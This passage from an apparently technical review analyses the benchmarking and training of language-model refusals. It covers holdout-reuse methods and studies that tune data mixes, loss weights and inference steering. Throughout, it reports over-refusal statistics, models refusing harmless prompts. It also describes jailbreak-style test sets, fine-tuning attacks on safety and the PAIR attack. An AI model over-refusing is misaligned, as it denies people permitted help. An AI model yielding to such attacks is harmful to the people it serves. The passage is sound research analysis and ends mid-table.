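The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that replacing any one held-out prompt hardly changes the probability of any answer. The developer therefore cannot learn much about individual prompts or fit the settings to their quirks. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, although its answers could still be off by the four-point tolerance.

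The proof assumes that the held-out prompts are independent draws from one distribution, that each prompt contributes a value between 0 and 1 to the score, and that the developer sees the held-out set only through the algorithm. For large held-out sets, the number of configurations can be exponential in the number of prompts if the number of failed comparisons grows less than quadratically. But the formula in the longer technical paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), requires about 5.6 million held-out prompts to keep 108 answers within five points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one. The formula's constants are conservative, and the method worked in the simulation with 10,000 examples, but the theorem does not support using it on 250 prompts.

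If the open set consists of canary prompts from the training data, the model will refuse few of them, and almost every comparison will use up budget. The technical paper allows any other source for the first estimate, so a separate set of prompts the model wasn't trained on would work. It also describes a one-sided version that uses budget only when the open set gives the better result.

### The Ladder

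Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where the organiser scores each submission on hidden labels. It needs only a test set and a step size η.

1. The organiser starts with no best score.
2. For each new submission, the organiser computes the error rate on the test set.
3. If this is lower than the previous best by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, publishes it and stores it as the new best.
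4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the previous best again.

A participant who improves by less than the step size η learns only that the improvement was smaller than η. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can change only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. This keeps the number of possible histories small enough for the union bound to work. With a suitable step size, the worst-case error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The guarantee applies only to the best score so far.

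Like Thresholdout, the Ladder assumes independent test examples from one distribution and a bounded score, and it limits what participants learn about the labels only if they have no other access to them. Its guarantee is also uninformative for small benchmarks. With 108 configurations and 250 prompts, no step size brings the theorem's 95% error limit below 50 points. The guarantee weakens when participants have several accounts and each account has its own ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Separate research groups that tune on one benchmark and read each other's results face a similar problem.

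For practical use, Blum and Hardt replace the fixed step with a rough significance test. A new score counts as an improvement if it beats the old one by more than the standard error of their difference. In the running example with correlation 0.75, that error is 1.3 points, so a new configuration would have to refuse at least four fewer prompts out of 250. This version has no formal guarantee, but it resisted a deliberate attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had itself shown little overfitting.

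Neither algorithm can protect XSTest or OR-Bench as they stand, because anyone can download the prompts and score a model privately as often as they like. A developer could still apply the Ladder's rule voluntarily by ignoring improvements smaller than the noise.

### Selection bias and benchmark-specific fit

The calculations so far cover only selection bias, but tuning can also inflate a score by fitting the model to that particular benchmark. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reports a related criticism, that researchers end up building models that exploit artefacts in the benchmark data.

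Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts from any source before tuning. After tuning, the developer reports a 5% refusal rate on the benchmark. The model refuses 7% of new prompts written to the same recipe, and still refuses 10% of harmless prompts from real users. Of the apparent five-point gain, two points are selection bias and three are benchmark-specific fit. If the developer had split the benchmark at random, tuned on one half and reported the rate on the other, that rate would on average have been close to 7%. The split would have revealed the selection bias but not the benchmark-specific fit. Adding more prompts written to that recipe would shrink the selection bias towards zero but would not reduce the benchmark-specific fit.

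Even for selection bias, one split of a small benchmark is a weak test. With 125 prompts in each half and a correlation of 0.75, the best of 108 equally good configurations should score 3.4 points higher on the half used to choose it than on the other half. The difference between the halves has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so a single split could easily show no gap, or one twice as large. Xu and colleagues average over 200 random splits for this reason. A developer who has saved every configuration's answers can do the same without training anything new, as long as the list of configurations was fixed in advance. This doesn't work after an adaptive search, because prompts from both halves have already influenced which configurations exist.

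A random split can also separate prompts that share a source. OR-Bench can contain several rewrites of one toxic seed prompt, and if two of them land on opposite sides of the split, a setting that suits the first by luck will probably suit the second. Keeping all versions of a seed on the same side avoids this. On XSTest, a developer could tune on seven of the ten types of safe prompt and test on the other three. That would catch settings that help only with particular types, though all ten share the same authors and one-sentence format.

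## Experiments that vary the training mix

Selection bias matters most when the settings being compared make little real difference, so it helps to know how much each setting changes the scores. The training mix is the proportions of refusal examples, canary prompts and ordinary data. In the experiments below, changing the mix sometimes moved the over-refusal rate by one prompt in a small test, and sometimes by about 60 percentage points.

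### Two early results

Two results from 2024 are mainly of historical interest because the models are old, but later experiments build on them. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta on ordinary instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples, each pairing a harmful instruction with a safe response written by GPT-3.5-turbo. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the training data, made the model much safer. Adding more also made it refuse more harmless prompts. At 2,000 examples, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of the 50 harmless prompts in the test, which were taken from XSTest. With so few prompts, a score just above one half is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 65%.

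Capability benchmarks did not reveal the over-refusal. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, like those in XSTest.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI included about 6,700 safety-related conversations in reinforcement learning. Some ended in a request that the model should refuse, and others in one it should answer, including borderline requests such as classifying a harmful text. A language model checked each answer against written rules for that kind of request, and the researchers added the resulting score to an ordinary helpfulness reward.

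The trained model had a combined F1 score for safety and usefulness of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. An F1 score is a harmonic mean, so a score of 95.8 requires at least 91.9% on both safety and usefulness. The helpful-only model was therefore already fairly safe on this test, and safety training could raise its score less than over-refusal could lower it. The models differed in reward as well as training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer.

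### One canary prompt for each harmful prompt

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* compares a canary proportion of zero with one of 50%. The researchers took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts. Each model answered every prompt 64 times, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the prompts that drew harmful answers sometimes but not always, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 2,488 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

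One training set contained the hardest half of these prompts (those that most often drew a harmful answer), and another contained a random half. The mixed versions kept the same harmful prompts in the same order and added a canary prompt after each one. The canaries were harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that look like jailbreaks.

The table shows harmful compliance on WildJailbreak, followed by refusal rates on three sets of harmless prompts. Two of these sets come from WildGuardMix, a related collection. The last column estimates the distance between the mean harm scores of harmful and harmless prompts. This estimate is calculated from the two WildJailbreak rates, using the assumptions of the earlier threshold example.

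| Model and training set | Harmful compliance | Refusals, WildJailbreak jailbreak-shaped | Refusals, WildGuardMix jailbreak-shaped | Refusals, WildGuardMix ordinary | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| 8B, hardest half with canaries | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
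| 8B, random half with canaries | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% | 1.9 |
| 3B before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% | 1.9 |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% | 1.0 |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% | 1.0 |
| 3B, hardest half with canaries | 3.4% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% | 1.4 |
| 3B, random half with canaries | 6.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% | 1.4 |

On the 8B model, canary prompts cut refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 74–84% to 30–51%, but harmful compliance on WildJailbreak rose by 3.0 points with the hardest half and 4.8 points with the random half. The 3B model showed the same pattern, but its over-refusal fell less.

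The distances show that training without canary prompts lowered the model's threshold for refusal and also made harmful and harmless prompts harder for it to tell apart. If only the threshold had moved, bringing harmful compliance on the 8B model down to 2.1% would have raised refusals to about 53%, not 84%. On the 8B model, canary prompts undid about two thirds of this loss of discrimination with the hardest half and nearly all of it with the random half. On the 3B model, they undid a little under half of it in both cases. No mixture beat the model's original trade-off curve. With a random half and canary prompts, the 8B model ended up almost exactly where a change of threshold alone would have put it.

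At the same canary proportion, training on the random half of the harmful prompts instead of the hardest half lowered refusals on the 8B model from 49% to 30% and raised harmful compliance from 5.1% to 7.9%. On the 3B model, both versions have a distance of 1.4, so the choice of half mainly moved the threshold.

Training brought no clear safety gain for the 8B model on WildGuardMix's harmful prompts, and it still left the model refusing far more harmless prompts than before. The model complied with 3.2% of the harmful prompts before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with canary prompts, and 4.4% with the random half. These results contradict the paper's claim that the mixed models comply with harmful prompts much less often than the original on all three of its safety benchmarks. The paper describes the safety cost of mixing as modest.

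Canary prompts reduced refusals more on tests from their own source, WildJailbreak, than on WildGuardMix's jailbreak-shaped prompts. The difference was 14 points in one of the four comparisons and one to six points in the others. This could reflect some overfitting to the benchmark, though refusals also fell on ordinary harmless prompts, which do not resemble the canary prompts. The scoring is also not independent of the training data, because the same classifier, WildGuard, picked the helpful answers for the canary prompts and measured the refusal rates.

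The researchers argue that canary prompts work because they look like jailbreaks, but they did not try mixing in ordinary harmless prompts instead. They used ordinary prompts only in a control run with no harmful ones. That control raised refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts from 22% to 32% on the 8B model, so fine-tuning may account for a small part of the rise to 84%. They also tested no proportion between zero and 50%, so the experiment cannot identify the best one. The paper lists a single random seed, but an effect of 22 to 49 points is too large to be an accident of one seed.

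### More refusals and no canary prompts

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, left out harmless prompts and varied the number of training examples. They trained four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families with direct preference optimisation. Each training pair consisted of two answers to a harmful prompt, a safe one written by another model and an unsafe one from the model being trained. The main safety test used topics and attack styles absent from training.

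Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, and on three of the four models most of that drop came within the first 2,000 pairs. On OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, refusals stayed roughly stable for three of the models with up to about 6,500 pairs. On Llama-3.1-70B they rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% on both the full benchmark and its hard subset at close to 4,000. Stopping at 2,000 pairs would have kept most of the safety gain and avoided that rise.

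That number does not carry over to other models. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-72B on sets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples, built by adding data from other collections. At 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate reached about 35% on the full benchmark and 70% on the hard subset, while Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable even at 100,000. Training settings do not explain the contrast between the two largest models, because Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B had the same learning rate and batch size. The smaller models were trained at a learning rate ten times lower, so comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-70B is less informative. The added data changed the training set's composition as well as its size.

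The researchers measured these refusal rates by matching responses against a list of phrases, and they warn that this method can mislead. The list includes "unethical" and "harm reduction", so a helpful answer about drug safety could count as a refusal. A separate measurement suggests the jump in Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate was real. After training, the model's open-ended answers on a knowledge test shared far fewer words with the reference answers, while its multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. That would happen if it had begun to refuse or hedge without losing knowledge.

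Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also advise against mixing safe data into safety training, which seems to contradict the results with canary prompts. They replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the harmful pairs with general preference data, and attacks succeeded more often as the share grew. However, they report only attack success for these runs, so their recommendation accounts for the increase in successful attacks, which also occurred in the canary experiment, but not for any reduction in over-refusal. General preference data may also affect over-refusal differently from prompts chosen because they look harmful.

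### The quality of the refusal examples

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, studied a different use of refusal examples. Fine-tuning a model for a task such as mathematics can weaken its safety training, so developers often add a small amount of safety data. The researchers fine-tuned three models on each of seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They took the safety examples from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three safety benchmarks.

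| Model | No safety data | Random, BeaverTails | Selected, BeaverTails | Random, Aegis | Selected, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

At the same 1% share, random examples from one dataset made every model safer on average, and random examples from the other made every model less safe. For the grade-school mathematics task GSM8K, which has 7,168 training examples, 1% is only about 72 safety examples. On Llama 3, that many examples lowered the attack success rate from 31% to 5% when they came from the first dataset and raised it to 68% when they came from the second.

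The likely reason is that BeaverTails pairs some harmful prompts with supposedly safe answers that are not refusals. In one example from the paper, the prompt is about how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the reference answer begins to help. A developer who counted every item in such a dataset as a refusal example would overestimate the share of refusals in the training mix.

The DataRx method ranks candidate examples by how much they would add to what the model already does. It computes one average of the model's internal activations over 100 refusals of harmful requests and another over 100 harmful answers. An answer's refusal score is its similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second. An example ranks high if its reference answer scores much higher than the model's own answer to the same prompt.

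Only part of the improvement comes from this ranking. DataRx considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, whereas the random baseline draws from the whole dataset. A simpler method that also keeps only refusals, and samples evenly across categories of harm, brought Llama 3 down from 59.2% to 27.9% on BeaverTails. The ranking may account for the further drop to 13.7% with DataRx. On Aegis, the simpler method scored 6.0% and DataRx 4.3%, so ranking mattered less with cleaner data. The paper later reports 17.2% instead of 13.7% for Llama 3 with DataRx on BeaverTails, but the order of the methods is the same.

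Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data in the GSM8K runs and measured over-refusal on XSTest. Mixtures that made the models safer generally raised over-refusal too. Larger shares of random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A small share of Aegis data made them much safer, but in some cases a larger share raised attack success again. The researchers suggest that a model trained on a narrow set of safety examples can overfit to particular kinds of risk.

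The wording of the refusals has a similarly large effect. *Refuse without Refusal* combined 1,024 ordinary instructions with 256 safety examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset, so refusals made up 20% of the mix. When each refusal began with a stock phrase and continued with a rationale, the trained Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 39% of the safe XSTest prompts. This rose to 60% when the stock phrase was moved to the end and to 71% when it was removed. With rationales that named the requested act and explained what was wrong with it, the figure reached 80%.

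Safety declined only slightly. Harmful compliance on the benchmark AdvBench was 2% with stock phrases at the beginning and 4% with the specific rationales, and on a second benchmark it was 2% and 5%. On Mistral-7B, the share of safe XSTest prompts fully answered rose from 49% to 83%, and harmful compliance rose somewhat more than in the results above. The paper reports the same trend with larger safety sets. The 41-point change in compliance, with the share of refusals held fixed, is comparable to the effect of adding canary prompts in the experiment above.

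### A scan with 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts

The experiments so far compare only a few mixtures, or report numbers for only a few. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) tests six and gives enough detail to show how chance affects the choice between them. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and works in Brazilian Portuguese. Its safety training data combined refusals of harmful prompts, helpful examples that serve as canary prompts, and general instructions.

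The researchers made the first three versions by trial and error, testing the model on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, which they call probes.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful examples | General examples | Harmful probes refused | Harmless probes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

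Adding 1,500 general examples cut refusals of the harmless probes by about half. Version 3 still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis, so the researchers added more copies of training examples about such crises, and refusals halved again. This is an adaptive choice of the kind described earlier, because the researchers used failures on the probes to decide what to add and then measured the improvement on the same probes.

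The researchers then varied the mix more systematically, keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples while raising the general data from 10% to 60% of the mix in steps of ten points. Five of the six results are below. The count of harmless refusals at 30% follows from the paper's combined score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful probes refused and the share of harmless probes answered.

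| General data | Total examples (approximate) | Harmful probes refused | Harmless probes refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,020 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 | 80.7 |
| 30% | 2,600 | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 | 92.1 |
| 40% | 3,030 | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 | 92.5 |
| 50% | 3,640 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 | 90.7 |
| 60% | 4,550 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 | 90.9 |

The paper concludes that over-refusal falls until general data makes up half of the mix and then rises again, and it recommends a share of 40%. The first part of the fall is probably real. If the two sets of answers were independent, a drop from 11 refusals to 2 would give a p-value of about 0.01 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The evidence for the recommendation is weaker. The models at 40% and 60% both refused 93.8% of the harmful probes, and their refusal rates on the harmless ones, 8.8% and 11.8%, differ by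 one prompt out of 34. The models at 40% and 50% differ by one harmful prompt and one harmless prompt.

Suppose six configurations all have a true over-refusal rate of 10%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.75. By the formula from the previous section, the lowest score on 34 prompts would on average be 3.3 points below the true rate, slightly more than the 2.9 points that one prompt is worth. The paper's combined score is also slightly higher at 60% than at 50%, which does not fit its claim that 40% to 50% beats both extremes.

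Two of the mixtures happen to be nearly identical, so comparing them shows how noisy the results are. Version 4 (v4) had 1,700 general examples, or 48.3% of the total, and the 50% mixture had about 1,820. According to the paper's table, the other two parts were the same size in both. The v4 model refused 15 harmful and 4 harmless probes, while the 50% model refused 14 and 2, a difference about as large as that between neighbouring points in the scan. However, the text elsewhere implies that v4 had only 145 helpful examples, which would make the two mixtures less alike. Menezes and colleagues call the result exploratory because they trained each mixture once and used so few probes.

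Because the scan kept the number of refusals and helpful examples fixed, adding general data more than doubled the size of the training set and therefore the number of training steps. It also lowered the share of helpful examples from 14% to 6% and the share of refusals from 76% to 34%. The early fall in over-refusal therefore cannot come from a higher share of helpful examples. It may come from the general data, the smaller share of refusals or the longer training.

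### From the probes to the final validation

The researchers released v4 and tested it on larger sets of 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. These results are for v4, not the 40% mixture recommended on the basis of the scan, although the two have the same safety score on the probes.

| Model | Harmful probes refused | Harmless probes refused | Harmful prompts refused, final | Harmless prompts refused, final |
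|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4, 48.3% general data | 93.8% (15 of 16) | 11.8% (4 of 34) | 97.2% (212 of 218) | 9.2% (17 of 184) |
| Scan, 40% general data | 93.8% (15 of 16) | 8.8% (3 of 34) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scan, 50% general data | 87.5% (14 of 16) | 5.9% (2 of 34) | Not reported | Not reported |

The correct comparison is between 11.8% and 9.2%. Comparing the scan's 8.8% with the final 9.2% would wrongly suggest a slight deterioration on new prompts. v4 did better in the final validation on both measures, although selection bias would be expected to make its scores worse there.

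This is weak evidence that selection bias was absent, because there were too few probes to detect it. The 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 99% for a score of 15 out of 16, and about 5% to 27% for 4 out of 34. The final results lie well inside these intervals, but much worse results would have too. The researchers also chose v4 from only three versions, and the scan came later, so selection bias was less of a risk than if they had chosen among dozens of configurations.

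The paper describes the final sets in one place as expanded from the probes and in another as distinct from them. This makes little difference to the result. If the final sets contain all the probes, and the model responded to them as before, removing the probes would leave 197 refusals of 202 harmful prompts (97.5%) and 13 refusals of 150 harmless ones (8.7%).

The larger test did allow useful comparisons with other models. The 95% interval for v4's refusal rate on harmful prompts runs from 94.1% to 98.7%, above the intervals of all four Portuguese models in the comparison. On harmless prompts its interval runs from 5.8% to 14.3%, and v4 differed significantly from only one of the four. Even 184 prompts are too few to distinguish over-refusal rates a few points apart, and most differences in the scan beyond 30% are that small.

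### What carries over between studies

In most of these experiments, adding refusals made models refuse more harmless prompts, and adding harmless examples made them refuse fewer, usually with some rise in compliance with harmful ones. This fits the earlier gradient account, in which both kinds of example shift the same margin. The clearest exception is Qwen-2.5-72B, whose refusal rate stayed stable with 100,000 examples. The rise at the end of the Manacá scan is too small to count as another exception.

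The right share of harmful prompts, by contrast, differs between experiments. The next table compares the share of harmful prompts in the training mix with the share of harmless test prompts that the model refused or did not fully answer.

| Model and training data | Harmful prompts in the mix | Harmless test prompts refused | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals that open with a stock phrase | 20% | 61% | XSTest |
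| Llama-3.1-8B, rationales that name the act | 20% | 20% | XSTest |
| Manacá, 60% general data | 34% | 12% | 34 probes |
| Llama-3-8B, random half with canary prompts | 50% | 30% | WildJailbreak |
| Manacá, 10% general data | 76% | 32% | 34 probes |
| Llama-3-8B, random half alone | 100% | 79% | WildJailbreak |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows are not a ranking. Still, a mix with 20% harmful prompts produced the second-highest rate in the table, and the two rows with that share differ by 41 points on the same test. A developer who copied a ratio from one of these papers would have little reason to expect the same result with other data.

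The number of examples is also a poor guide, because the number needed depends on the model and the training method. About 2,000 preference pairs were enough to make most of the Llama and Qwen models much safer. Menezes and colleagues used the same method on their own model, Manacá, with a public set of about 28,400 pairs, and it did not become safer. In an earlier attempt on the previous generation of Manacá, the model learned to separate preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly but still refused none of the 16 harmful probes. The Llama and Qwen models had already gone through extensive safety training, whereas Manacá had almost none. Preference training may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse in the Llama and Qwen models, while in Manacá it would have had to create one.

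Results also depend on how refusals are scored. In the final validation of v4, a phrase-based scorer found six harmful prompts that the model had apparently not refused, a rate of 2.8%. The researchers read all six responses and counted one real failure, or 0.46%. Four were refusals in unexpected wording. The paper describes no such check on the harmless prompts, where the scorer would count any refusal it missed as an answer, so the true over-refusal rate may be higher than 9.2%. *Refuse without Refusal* counts even partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures to comply, which is one reason its 61% is not directly comparable with rates from a phrase-based scorer.

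## Experiments that vary rejection strength and loss weights

Even after settling on the training data, a developer can change how strongly training pushes the model towards refusal. Many values work equally well if safety and helpfulness barely change near the chosen one, but if they change sharply, a value that suits one set of prompts may work poorly on another.

### Weights on the training loss

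Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, report a direct sweep of a loss weight. Their method freezes the language model and trains a few extra input vectors, called control tokens, for each topic that an operator might want to block. With the tokens for betting in front of a request, the model should refuse requests about betting and answer everything else. For requests that the model should refuse, training raises the probability of a fixed refusal. For requests that it should answer, the loss is

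language-modelling loss + λ × KL(model without tokens ‖ model with tokens).

The second term penalises any change the tokens make to the answer. This λ weights helpfulness, so raising it should act like lowering the balance weight.

The researchers tried values of λ from 0.4 to 1.6 on Llama-3.1-8B, with two or three topics blocked at once. The model refused nearly all requests on the blocked topics at every value. Over-refusal stayed lowest for λ between 0.8 and 1.2 and was higher outside that range. The main experiments use 1.0, the middle of the range, so a small error in the weight would have little effect.

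The prompts may partly explain why the sweep was flat. Peng and colleagues wrote 500 requests on each of five topics (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex) and 500 general ones. Mainstream models answer all of these by default. The over-refusal rate counts refusals of requests outside the blocked topics, and a request about horror rarely looks like one about betting, so a sweep on canary prompts might be less flat.

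The rise in over-refusal above 1.2 is hard to explain. A larger λ should keep answers to benign requests closer to the original model's, and so reduce over-refusal. Peng and colleagues suggest that a large λ makes the safety boundary spread too far, but that effect would be more expected from a larger weight on the refusal loss than from a larger weight on benign requests. The rise could also be noise. With three topics blocked, the test set has only 300 different prompts outside them, and the over-refusal rate at λ = 1 was about 2%, so a rise of one percentage point would mean three more refused prompts. Peng and colleagues do not state whether they ran the sweep on the validation set or the test set. The rise at low values is better supported, because removing the KL term (λ = 0) also increased over-refusal.

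With three topics blocked, increasing the number of control tokens per topic from two to five lowered over-refusal from 6.2% to 2.0% without reducing refusals on the blocked topics. The extra tokens gave the method more capacity to separate the topics, which changing a loss weight cannot add.

A far larger range of outcomes appears in the work of Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*. They take models that already refuse harmful requests and fine-tune them on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, to see whether a penalty can keep the models safe. The loss is

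α × fine-tuning loss + β × KL penalty,

where the first term teaches the harmful answers and the second penalises drift from the original model. Here the KL penalty is the safety term. The researchers tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for each weight and measured attack success on HEx-PHI, the benchmark of harmful instructions that also supplied the training data. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the attack success rate was 9.3% on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.7% on a Llama model of the same size. With the two weights swapped, it was above 89%.

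The grid uses only three values for each weight, but it tests a wide range of balances between them. AdamW rescales each step, so multiplying both weights by the same number changes little, and the results depend mostly on the ratio β/α. The nine combinations give seven different ratios, from 1/9 to 9, so the 80-point fall in attack success comes from an 81-fold change in this ratio. That averages about 13 points per doubling, which is still steep.

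The safest combination may be safe because the models learned very little. Fine-tuning raised their attack success rates only slightly, from 8.7% to 9.3% and from 5.0% to 6.7%. Learning little is the aim when the data are harmful, but the same weights could also stop a model from learning a useful task, and the grid has no helpfulness score to show this. The lowest attack success rate was at the edge of the grid, so a larger ratio might have been even safer.

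Goel and colleagues then use 0.1 and 0.9 as the limits for the weights in an adaptive method. A critic model scores the risk s of each training batch from 0 to 1, and the method sets β = 0.1 + 0.8s and α = 1 − β. On purely harmful data, this gave attack success rates of 9.1% and 6.7%, almost the same as the fixed weights at the corner of the grid. This is expected because s should stay near 1 when every example is harmful.

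Adaptation should help more when the data are mixed. With 5% harmful examples among ordinary instructions, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 88.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7% with the adaptive method. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, was 0.76 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.71 with the adaptive method. Constrained fine-tuning, an earlier method that does not adapt to risk, had an attack success rate of 8.7% and a win rate of 0.73. These figures give little support to the researchers' suggestion that the trade-off between safety and utility is an artefact of objectives that do not adapt, because the constrained method was only slightly less safe than the adaptive one and was slightly more useful. The comparison also leaves out a fixed β of 0.9.

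### More passes over the same data

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They used the ordinary fine-tuning loss to teach the model to refuse harmful prompts. To protect its helpful answers, they added a KL penalty on benign prompts that keeps its answers close to those of the original model.

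The researchers did not vary the weight between the two losses. Their code weights each loss by its number of tokens, so the length of the answers affects the balance. For example, 40,000 refusals of 200 tokens would count as much as 5,000 benign answers of 1,600 tokens. A developer who shortened the refusals would reduce the weight on the refusal loss without changing any setting.

They did save a copy of the model after each epoch (one pass over the training data), for up to 12 epochs. More epochs should increase rejection strength. The table shows results on political prompts, the average of three general safety benchmarks, and results on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest. The last column uses the two columns before it to estimate the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. This estimate makes the same assumptions as before and counts every safe answer to a harmful prompt as a refusal.

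| Training data | Epochs | Political manipulation refused | Unsafe answers, general harmful prompts | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% | 2.7 |
| Refusals only | 4 | 84.8% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 2.3 |
| Refusals only | 12 | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 2.3 |
| Refusals, plus benign prompts with borrowed answers | 12 | 79.5% | 18.5% | 13.2% | 2.0 |
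| Refusals, plus benign prompts with the model's own answers | 12 | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 2.7 |

When the model was trained on refusals alone, nearly all of the change happened in the first four epochs. The curve is flat from there to epoch 12, with the model refusing about three quarters of the safe XSTest prompts. Most of this over-refusal comes from a shift in the refusal threshold. At the untrained model's distance, a threshold shift large enough to reach the same safety would have produced an over-refusal rate of about 62%.

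Adding benign prompts reversed the effect of longer training. Between epochs 4 and 12, XSTest refusals fell from 25.2% to 13.2% with answers from another dataset, and from 5.2% to 3.0% with the model's own answers. López-Ávila and colleagues also find that longer training can increase harmful compliance, though not steadily with each epoch. By epoch 12, the model trained with its own answers had nearly regained its original scores on general prompts but still refused 76% of the political ones. This may be because the model learns refusals quickly, since they are worded alike, while the KL penalty takes longer to restore its other answers. The number of epochs reliably measures rejection strength only when nothing in the training data discourages refusal.

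The researchers repeated three training runs with a second random seed. At the same epoch, the two seeds differed by up to 8.0 points (20 prompts) on XSTest and by up to 2.3 points in unsafe answers. The fall from 25.2% to 13.2% is larger than both of these differences, but the fall from 5.2% to 3.0% is smaller than both. MOSAIC's sweep has no repeated runs, so a change of a few points between neighbouring weights could be due to the random seed.

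### Strength applied at inference

Researchers can also push a model towards refusal after training, while it generates an answer. The strength of the push plays a similar role to the balance weight, but varying it takes much less compute because each new value only requires generating a new set of answers.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, mix the predictions of the main model with those of a small model trained to be safe. When the method intervenes, the probability of each candidate for the next token is

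(1 − α) × main model's probability + α × safety model's probability,

and the method picks the most likely token. Suppose the main model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the safety model gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The answer switches to "Sorry" once α passes 0.41. Other prompts switch at other values, so the curve for a whole benchmark is steep where many of its prompts switch at about the same α and flat where few do. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same setting very different slopes.

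In the full method, a running total of the disagreement between the two models determines when to intervene, and a second part chooses α for each prompt. To study α alone, the researchers removed the second part and held α fixed. They measured attack success, performance on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and the share of FalseReject's harmless prompts that the model answered. No fixed value gave both high safety and high utility. At high α, attack success fell quickly and utility declined almost in a straight line. At low α, utility levelled off, while each further reduction in α lowered safety by more.

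Shen and colleagues conclude that the useful middle range of α is narrow, and they choose 0.1 for prompts that look safe and 0.9 for prompts that look risky. Near 0.1, small changes in α barely affect utility but change safety a lot, while near 0.9 utility is still falling as α rises. The main model rates each prompt's severity and three other aspects of risk from 0 to 10. The overall risk is either the severity score or the average of severity and the mean of the two highest other scores, whichever is higher. A prompt with a severity of 4 and other scores of 8, 7 and 2 gets a risk of 5.75. Since this is above 5, the method uses α = 0.9.

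The next table shows how the full method changed three models. The attack is PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target answers it.

| Model | Attack success | FalseReject prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
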